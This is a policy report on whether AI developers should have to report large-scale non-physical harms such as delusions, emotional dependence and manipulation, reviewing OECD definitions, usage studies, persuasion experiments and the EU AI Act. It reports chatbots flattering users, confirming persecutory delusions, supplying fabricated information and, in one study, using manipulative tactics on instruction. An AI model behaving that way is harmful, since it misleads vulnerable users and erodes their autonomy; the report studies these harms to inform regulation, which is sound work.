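# Reporting duties for large-scale non-physical harms from AI

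## Which harms are meant, and what a reporting duty is

An AI incident reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority when its AI has contributed to a defined kind of harm. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such duties for makers of highly capable AI models. Legislators wrote most of these rules with deaths, injuries, damaged property and cyberattacks in mind. Chatbots may also cause non-physical harms, such as depression, false beliefs or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It is unsettled whether developers should have to report these harms, and the question is harder when the harm is spread over millions of people.

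Other industries have used incident reports for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine of these industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and pharmaceuticals. They note that AI can cause harm in ways that traditional safety science did not anticipate, such as psychological manipulation and damage to mental health.

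### Physical and non-physical harm

Physical harm is bodily injury or damage to property. Non-physical harm is harm to a person's mind, beliefs, autonomy, dignity or relationships. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists reported cases of several kinds. A 17-year-old in Texas suffered a mental injury, developing severe anxiety and depression for the first time while using Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters. A 76-year-old retiree with a cognitive impairment believed that his relationship with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona from Meta, was real (a distorted belief). A user of Ani, a companion character in the chatbot Grok, became distressed and irritable when it went offline for three days (emotional dependence).

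People can lose dignity because of an AI product they never used. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an application to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which they then shared. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that safeguards aimed at an application's users could not have protected these girls, because they were not users.

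All of these are reported cases, and a report does not establish how much the AI contributed. The Texas teenager, for example, might have become depressed without the AI.

Harm to autonomy can occur without any visible damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which means influencing people toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates two harms that manipulation can do. Process harm is the manipulation itself, which subverts a person's ability to deliberate, so it is present every time. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows, and there may be none. Suppose a companion chatbot makes a user feel guilty for logging off, and she stays another ten minutes. The outcome is trivial, but on this account she has still suffered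 a process harm. An authority that asked only about outcomes would miss this case, but requiring reports of every process harm would produce more reports than it could handle.

Mental illness is hard to classify as a physical or non-physical harm because some laws and standards treat it as a health harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) place psychological harm and harm to mental health under "health". They note that product safety laws and standards increasingly include psychological harm, though it is harder to assess and quantify than physical injury. The EU AI Act's definition of reportable outcomes, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes "serious harm to a person's health" but does not specify whether this covers mental health. A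 rule about health may therefore require reporting of diagnosed depression but not of a user's slow withdrawal from friends and family without a diagnosis. This report treats both as non-physical harms, however a statute classifies them.

Suicide is difficult to classify for a different reason, because the outcome is physical but the route to it is psychological. One case that Jiao and colleagues examine is that of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. They coded the harm by its outcome, as loss of life, in the category "Physical & Health". They recorded the psychological route only under "failure mode", their term for the way the system went wrong, as overreliance or misleading human-like design. But they classify self-harm as "Psychological", so two teenagers with similar histories could be placed in different categories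 if only one of them died. Self-harm accounts for 69 of the 1,331 incidents involving children that they collected.

Trained people disagree about these categories, too. When two members of the team independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the harm category was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

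For a reporting duty, it helps to separate the two parts of a case like this. The death is a physical harm, but the dependence or despair that came before it is a non-physical harm that could in principle have been reported while the person was still alive.

### Harm that is serious because of the numbers

Population-scale harm is harm that is serious because it affects many people, even if each case is mild, rare or hard to prove. It comes in two forms.

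In one form, a very small share of a very large group suffers severe harm. Take a chatbot with a billion weekly users, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and suppose that one user in 10,000 shows signs of a worsening delusion in a given week:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000 people.

A rate of 0.01% would look negligible in a test of a few thousand conversations, and might not appear at all, but in a population of a billion it amounts to 100,000 people. In any population that size, many people are delusional in any given week without a chatbot being involved. The 100,000 would include some of them, so it is not a count of people the chatbot harmed. Measuring that harm requires knowing how many people would have been delusional without the chatbot.

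In the other form, most users suffer slight harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports an experiment designed around the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to society, so the harm to each participant was ostensibly low. Some harm of this kind affects everyone but never becomes serious for any one person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of manipulative AI-generated content that erodes public trust in sources of information.

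Slight harm to most people can also turn into severe harm to some of them. Suppose that scores on a loneliness questionnaire follow a bell curve, and that clinicians worry about anyone more than two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of people. If a chatbot made every user lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves. But the share of users above the line would rise to about 2.9%, which is roughly six million more people among a billion users. These numbers are invented, but the effect follows from the shape of a bell curve. Harm of this sort tends to be ongoing, with no clear start and no single event to report.

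In this report, whether a harm is population-scale depends on how many people it affects, and those people need have no connection beyond using the same product. Jiao and colleagues use the similar phrase "population-level harm" to mean harm that spreads beyond the child directly affected, as when fake images of one pupil circulate through a whole school, which may involve only a few dozen people.

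### Who would have to report

A developer, which EU law calls a provider, is the company that builds an AI model or system and places it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Under the AI Act, a person who uses one privately at home is not a deployer. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change either definition (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

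The difference between a model and a system matters as much. A model is roughly the trained network, meaning its architecture and the numerical parameters set during training. According to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

Suppose company A trains a language model. Company B builds a companion app on it, adding a character, a memory of past conversations and a chat interface. A youth charity then offers the app to teenagers. Company A is the developer of a model, company B is the developer of a system, and the charity is a deployer. If company A also runs its own chatbot, as the largest AI companies do, it is also the developer of a system.

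A change that A makes to the model could worsen the behaviour of every app that relies on it, but B may hold the months of conversation that would reveal the damage. Some features are also hard to assign to either A or B. The memory belongs to B's system, but how the app uses something a user confided depends largely on A's model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem because laws such as the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different obligations. When the border between model and system is unclear, it is also unclear which provider has which obligations.

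### Incident reports, periodic reports and risk documentation

An incident report is a notice, sent to an authority within a set time, that a defined harmful event has happened. A periodic report is due on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened, and usually contains figures that the authority can compare with earlier ones. Risk documentation consists of the assessments, safety frameworks and model reports in which a company describes possible harms and its safeguards against them. The company writes these before any harmful event or independently of one.

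Company B's app illustrates all three. Before launch, B writes risk documentation acknowledging that the app might reinforce a user's delusions and explaining how B has tried to prevent this. Every six months, B sends the regulator a periodic report giving the share of conversations that showed signs of delusional thinking. In March, a user whose delusions the app had encouraged for weeks is admitted to hospital. B learns of it and files an incident report with the regulator within the legal deadline. The admission could trigger an incident report because it had a date and a victim. If the share of conversations showing signs of delusional thinking rose from two in 10,000 to three over six months, the increase would appear in the periodic figures but might never lead to an incident report under a rule written for events.

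Risk documentation can be voluntary, as it is under the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which started in February 2025. Organisations use the framework to describe their practices against an international code of conduct for advanced AI. Twenty have made submissions, according to a summary on the page for the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. A submission can be thorough without disclosing whether anyone has been harmed.

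Authorities collect incident reports to learn from failures, so that others can avoid them, and to hold companies accountable, which may mean fining them. Wei and Heim warn that these purposes conflict. Companies that fear a fine are less forthcoming, and few existing systems serve both purposes.

The contents of a report also affect which harms an authority can see. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form for the OECD with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The type of harm is a mandatory field, and its options include psychological and reputational harm, so the form can record a non-physical case. The number of people affected is optional, although for population-scale harm it is close to the only fact that matters. Severity is mandatory, but in the OECD's existing database of incidents taken from news reports, the severity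 categories (hazard, injury and death) relate mostly to physical harm.

### The OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard

Most international discussion of AI incidents starts from the definitions in Perset and Aranda's paper. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

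- (a) injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an occurrence of the same sort that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The term includes near misses, in which harm almost happened. (Wei and Heim use the word more narrowly, for a flaw in the system itself, and class near misses as incidents.)

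Several non-physical harms fall within the OECD's definition. Perset and Aranda list mental health under (a). They use (c) for damage to an individual's reputation and for "intangible harms" such as hate speech and disinformation. Harm to democratic processes goes under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure and under (d) elsewhere. Their paper does not mention emotional dependence. The placements in the last three rows below are inferences from its wording.

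| Harm | Place in the OECD's definition |
|---|---|
| Mental injury | (a), explicitly |
| Lost dignity | (c), explicitly where it takes the form of damage to reputation |
| Distorted belief | (c) if disinformation is the cause; (a) if the belief is part of a mental illness |
| Emotional dependence | (a), but only once it damages mental health |
| Loss of public trust | (d), as harm to communities |

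The definition also leaves some room for gradual harm, because "circumstance" is a looser word than "event". Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that a serious incident can cause prolonged harm. A company that sees worrying signs in its data but cannot yet show that anyone is worse off might have a hazard to report, if harm is plausible. The paper does not settle how plausible the harm must be or how many smaller incidents make a serious one. It leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious and which incidents and hazards to address.

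The definitions are not law and do not require companies to report anything. Legislators have to decide whether developers must report non-physical harm that is spread over a large population. If so, they also have to decide whether the duty should be a notice after a defined event, figures at regular intervals, fuller risk documentation, or some combination of these.

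## What is known about psychological harm and manipulation at scale

Developers have measured how often worrying conversations occur across very large numbers of users, but these measurements cannot show what caused the users' distress. Researchers have also run experiments that can show whether chatbots change how people feel, think and act, but most of these followed volunteers for a few minutes or weeks.

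### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how common three kinds of sensitive conversation were. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and defined each kind. The first concerns psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, and mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy.

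| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied OpenAI's percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and arrived at 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal plans. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the three numbers would count those users more than once.

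*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenAI's 0.07% figure to users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". The figure is too low for that combined group, because OpenAI measured suicidal ideation separately and found it about twice as common.

OpenAI calls the numbers its current best estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable, since its definitions and users will change. Its detection system accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Some cases are hard to detect from a single message because, as OpenAI explains in a separate post, signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. The work it describes there on recognising risk over time covers self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional attachment.

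All three percentages describe users, but how ChatGPT answered them matters at least as much for a reporting duty. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about mental health and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish how common such responses were in ordinary use before or after the update. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers. So the public knows roughly how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, but not how many of them received a reply that could have made things worse.

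### Claude conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed both sides of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI models to read the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them.

The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

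A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. On the scale for distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, agreeing with a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting the user, using language such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Flattering agreement with what users already believed was much more common than outright invention.

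Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though both were above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

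The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, although the numbers are close. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and on this scale they rated what Claude did. A count like OpenAI's would include a delusional user who received a careful answer, but not a healthy user who received fabricated information. The reverse is true of a count like Sharma and colleagues'.

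Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and often that they had acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Misclassified conversations could instead make the rates too high.

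The checks on the classifier were fairly loose. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. A classifier could meet that standard while often rating moderate cases as severe, so the check offers little reassurance about the rates of severe cases.

The rates also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, Claude's overall rate would fall even if Claude treated lonely users the same as before.

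To look for a trend, the team needed older data, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. (Gomez and colleagues attach this trend to the 1.5 million conversations, which came from a single week and could not show one.)

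The rise has several possible explanations, and Sharma and colleagues do not choose between them. Personal topics became more common, but rates also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot explain the whole rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

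Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings were below average only where users had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often regretted. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear about actions users regretted much more often than about false beliefs.

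### Trials on loneliness and dependence

Randomised trials can show cause and effect, but only for what the researchers randomise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, with instructions to spend at least five minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

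On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned each person's mode and topic but let participants choose how long to talk. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for changes during the trial.

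The comparisons between modes and topics are more reliable, and their results are mixed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on ChatGPT. People using either voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, although these advantages shrank among heavier users. These comparisons are still weakened by holding time spent constant, because the assigned mode affected how long people talked.

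The participants were also light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours each day with a companion character, as in some of the cases that lead people to ask for reporting duties.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial with a control group, which Fang and colleagues' study lacked. For three weeks, participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial and gives the number of participants as 183. Four weeks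 after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

That is some evidence against large, quick effects on the average user, but a trial of this size would miss small ones. By the standard formula, a trial with 183 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.1 standard deviation shift in the earlier loneliness example, a trial would need about 3,100 people.

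Longer studies exist, but they are not randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can fully recover what happened to the other 743. As in the ChatGPT trial, people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the chatbot.

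### Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

The evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again.

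The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. They shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had prepared in advance. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a human.

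AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when they had heard false ones. If people cannot tell that a chatbot has misled them, asking them whether they feel misled will not measure this kind of harm.

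In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on it.

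I would not read 1.9 points as harmless, because it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up. But these experiments do not measure harm. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, mainly with information, which may leave them better informed if it is true. The results show what a political campaign could do with such a model, but not how far an ordinary chatbot shifts its users' opinions when nobody has asked it to.

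*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health. For one group, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For a second group, they gave the model the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

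In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers had asked it to, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet people in the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they changed their views or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A developer could count manipulative phrases in its own records fairly easily, but the count would be a poor measure of how many people the model had influenced.

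Results from one setting did not carry over well to others. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The investments and health supplements were fictitious for ethical reasons, so nobody came to real harm. The studies also left out companionship and mental health, where most reported cases of emotional dependence and delusion arise.

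### Delusions and the missing comparison

Delusions have the weakest evidence relative to the seriousness of the harm. Sharma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Østergaard and colleagues for cases that link long AI conversations to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. Their own data include many conversations in which Claude encouraged such beliefs. I think chatbots probably make delusions worse sometimes, but we cannot determine from cases and transcripts how often this happens, or how many of these people would have become as ill without a chatbot.

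Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom of mental illness. A person who is becoming manic may hardly sleep and want to talk all night, and a chatbot is always available. The records would show long, strange conversations followed by a breakdown whether the chatbot worsened the illness, had no effect or slightly delayed the breakdown.

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms are present in every society, so its 0.07% figure should be compared with the rate in the general population. A suitable rate is hard to find because surveys of mental illness usually count people who meet the criteria for a diagnosis over a year or a lifetime, while OpenAI counted possible signs in text over a week. The comparison group would also have to match ChatGPT's users in age and country. Even then, a lower rate among users would not show that the chatbot does no harm, because many people with psychosis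 would never mention their symptoms to it.

Comparing similar users who receive different versions of a chatbot would be more informative. OpenAI compared versions of GPT-5 by how well they replied to people in distress. To learn whether the better replies helped, it would need to know how those people were doing weeks later.

### Who can see the harm

A developer usually cannot find that out from its own records. In the earlier companion app example, suppose nobody tells company B that its user was admitted to hospital. B's records show only that his conversations stopped, as they would if he had got bored or switched to a competitor.

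Gomez and colleagues describe this problem for dangerous uses of AI more generally, where the developer may observe the event that leads to harm but the harm happens outside its systems. The developer can also have only a partial view of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues, for privacy reasons, examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user from one to the next. Company A, which only supplies the model, may see even less.

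The hospital has the opposite problem. Its doctors can diagnose psychosis and find out when he stopped sleeping, and his family can say when he stopped answering the phone. But the doctors may not know that he used the app, and without the transcripts they cannot tell whether it challenged his beliefs or reinforced them. A doctor who sees one such patient a year also cannot tell how many others there are in the country.

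When the harm is slight and spread over everyone, doctors and families may not notice it. A developer can compare millions of conversations from month to month for signs of harm, although it can't observe people's health this way.

Researchers can study people's conversations with a chatbot alongside their wellbeing if those people agree to it. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues had both participants' messages and their answers to questionnaires about loneliness and dependence. Doing the same for all of a chatbot's users would mean matching private conversations to medical records, which many users would reasonably refuse. A more modest step is for companies to count the same things in the same way. Sharma and colleagues have published their definitions and prompts so that other developers can repeat their measurement.

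## What must be reported under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49). Under that definition, the developer of a leading model probably has to report a serious mental illness that the model helped to cause. The developer probably does not have to report emotional dependence among millions of users, or a shift in their political beliefs, unless someone has also broken a law that protects fundamental rights.

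### The definition of a serious incident

In the text that the European Commission publishes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
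- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

Three invented cases can test this list. In the first, the man who went into hospital after company B's companion app encouraged his delusions is diagnosed with a psychotic illness. In the second, two million people in the EU come to depend on a chatbot. They see less of their friends and feel anxious without it, but none has a diagnosis. In the third, a chatbot with fifty million European users moves their average opinion on immigration by two points on a 100-point scale over a year, although nobody instructed it to.

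The man's illness fits (a). The European Commission's September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists "serious psychological disease" among serious harms to health. Under the guidance, a disease is serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A condition that requires a hospital stay also counts, and the man's illness meets both criteria.

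Most of the two million dependent users do not qualify. Doctors have no standard diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so a company could argue that it is not a disease. The Act also refers to the health of "a person", and the Commission's list, adapted from guidance on medical devices, describes the conditions of individual patients. A user who lost his job because he could not leave the app alone might qualify by himself. For the others, the best argument is a footnote in which the Commission adds that seriousness should generally take account of the scale and scope of the harm. The Commission does not explain how, and neither the Act nor the draft has a rule for combining mild cases.

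A change of political opinion is not an illness, so (a) does not cover the third case. Point (b) does not cover it either, because the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive about the assets and systems that essential services need, whereas the OECD's definition could include elections. Under the Commission's draft, (b) could cover the permanent loss of a civil registry, but not a change in voters' opinions.

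None of the three cases involves harm to property or the environment, so (d) does not cover them either. The OECD's definition of a serious incident is very similar to the EU's, but it also includes serious harm to communities, the category that damage to democratic life would fit most naturally.

### Breaches of fundamental-rights obligations

For non-physical harm, (c) is the most promising outcome on the list and the hardest to apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity, mental integrity and freedom of thought, and a manipulative chatbot could plausibly affect all of them. But (c) also requires that someone has broken an obligation in EU law that protects the affected right. An employer that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity breaks EU equality law, but it is much less obvious which law a company breaks when its users grow lonely or change their minds about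 immigration.

The European Commission would narrow (c) further by requiring a report only when a breach significantly interferes with Charter rights "on a large scale". The Act does not require the breach to be serious, but the Commission reasons that Article 73 is about serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that call for no action. The Commission's examples, none of which involves manipulation or mental harm, are recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and biometric identification that often misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds.

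The number of people affected therefore matters differently under (a) and (c). One person's serious illness is enough for (a), while mild illness in two million people may not be. Under (c), on the Commission's reading, an unlawful violation of one person's dignity would not be reportable, but the same violation of two million people's dignity would be. Mass dependence and mass persuasion easily affect enough people for (c), but they fall outside it because it is hard to name the law that the company broke.

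### Products that work as intended

A harm on the list is reportable only if it results from an "incident or malfunctioning", and the Act does not define an incident. The European Commission's draft describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider claims in its documentation. The Commission gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples.

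A companion app that confirms a user's delusions is presumably deviating from its design. But if a company designs an app to make users feel attached and they do, the app is working as intended, so the company could argue that no incident has occurred, however many people now depend on the app. The OECD's definition avoids this problem by including harm from the ordinary use of an AI system.

The incident must also have caused the harm. The Commission's test is met if the harm would not have occurred without the incident, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a physician then gives the wrong treatment. By analogy, a chatbot that persuades a man to stop taking his medication could indirectly cause his relapse. The Commission would exclude harm from a user's wrong and unexpected behaviour, but not harm from misuse that the provider could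 reasonably foresee.

This test works better for accidents than for increased risks. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users would have a psychotic episode this year without a chatbot, and 120 do with it. The chatbot has caused about 20 of those 120 episodes, or about 10,000 among fifty million users. For any one patient, though, the probability that the chatbot was the cause is only about one in six (20/120), so no single case would pass a test of "more probable than not". Article 73 may be less strict than the Commission's test, because it requires a report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The legislators did not give a figure for that likelihood.

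### Reports on high-risk systems

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. In some cases the report goes to the EU's AI Office instead, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Since July 2026 the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a leading developer's own chatbot were high-risk, reports about it would therefore normally go to the AI Office.

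The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". If time is short, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. A company that wanted to change its chatbot the morning after a user's suicide might therefore have to notify them first.

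A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and the European Commission would interpret "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report the incident itself. These duties could matter for gradual psychological harm, because a school or charity that uses an AI system may notice a change in a person before the provider does.

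A widespread infringement, defined in Article 3(61), is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. It qualifies if the harm reaches people in at least two countries besides the one where the conduct took place or the company is based. It also qualifies if the same company commits the same kind of infringement in at least three countries at once. A chatbot available throughout the EU could easily meet either condition. The Commission's examples of collective interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so the term seems to fit mass dependence and mass persuasion well.

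But the Commission would require a report only if the widespread infringement is also a serious incident. On that reading, the term "widespread infringement" shortens a deadline from 15 days to two and adds no new harm to the list. The wording leaves some doubt, because Article 73(3) sets the two-day limit for "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" affecting infrastructure, as if these were alternatives. The Commission's own draft also says early on that the duty applies to "serious incidents and widespread infringements".

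The answer matters because EU law that protects individuals includes consumer law, which is broader than fundamental rights law. If a widespread infringement were enough by itself, a company that used unlawful sales tactics to keep lonely users subscribed in three countries might have two days to report it. But the Commission is probably right, because the two-day limit applies to the report required by Article 73(1), which is a report of a serious incident.

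### Chatbots and the high-risk category

Article 73 applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is a high-risk system, and most are not. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The list does not include general conversation or companionship. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

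Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence an election or how people vote. A political party's persuasion chatbot could therefore be high-risk, but a general chatbot that shifted opinions just as far without anyone intending it to would not be.

Annex III also includes emotion recognition, but the Act limits this term to inferences from biometric data. An AI companion that inferred sadness from the sound of a user's voice might be high-risk, while one that inferred it from typed messages would not be, even though the user could be equally dependent on either.

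A therapy chatbot might be a medical device, and some medical devices that use AI are high-risk. Even if the chatbot were high-risk, Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The EU's medical device rules have their own system for reporting harm to health.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

Even for systems clearly on the Annex III list, Article 73 probably has no practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

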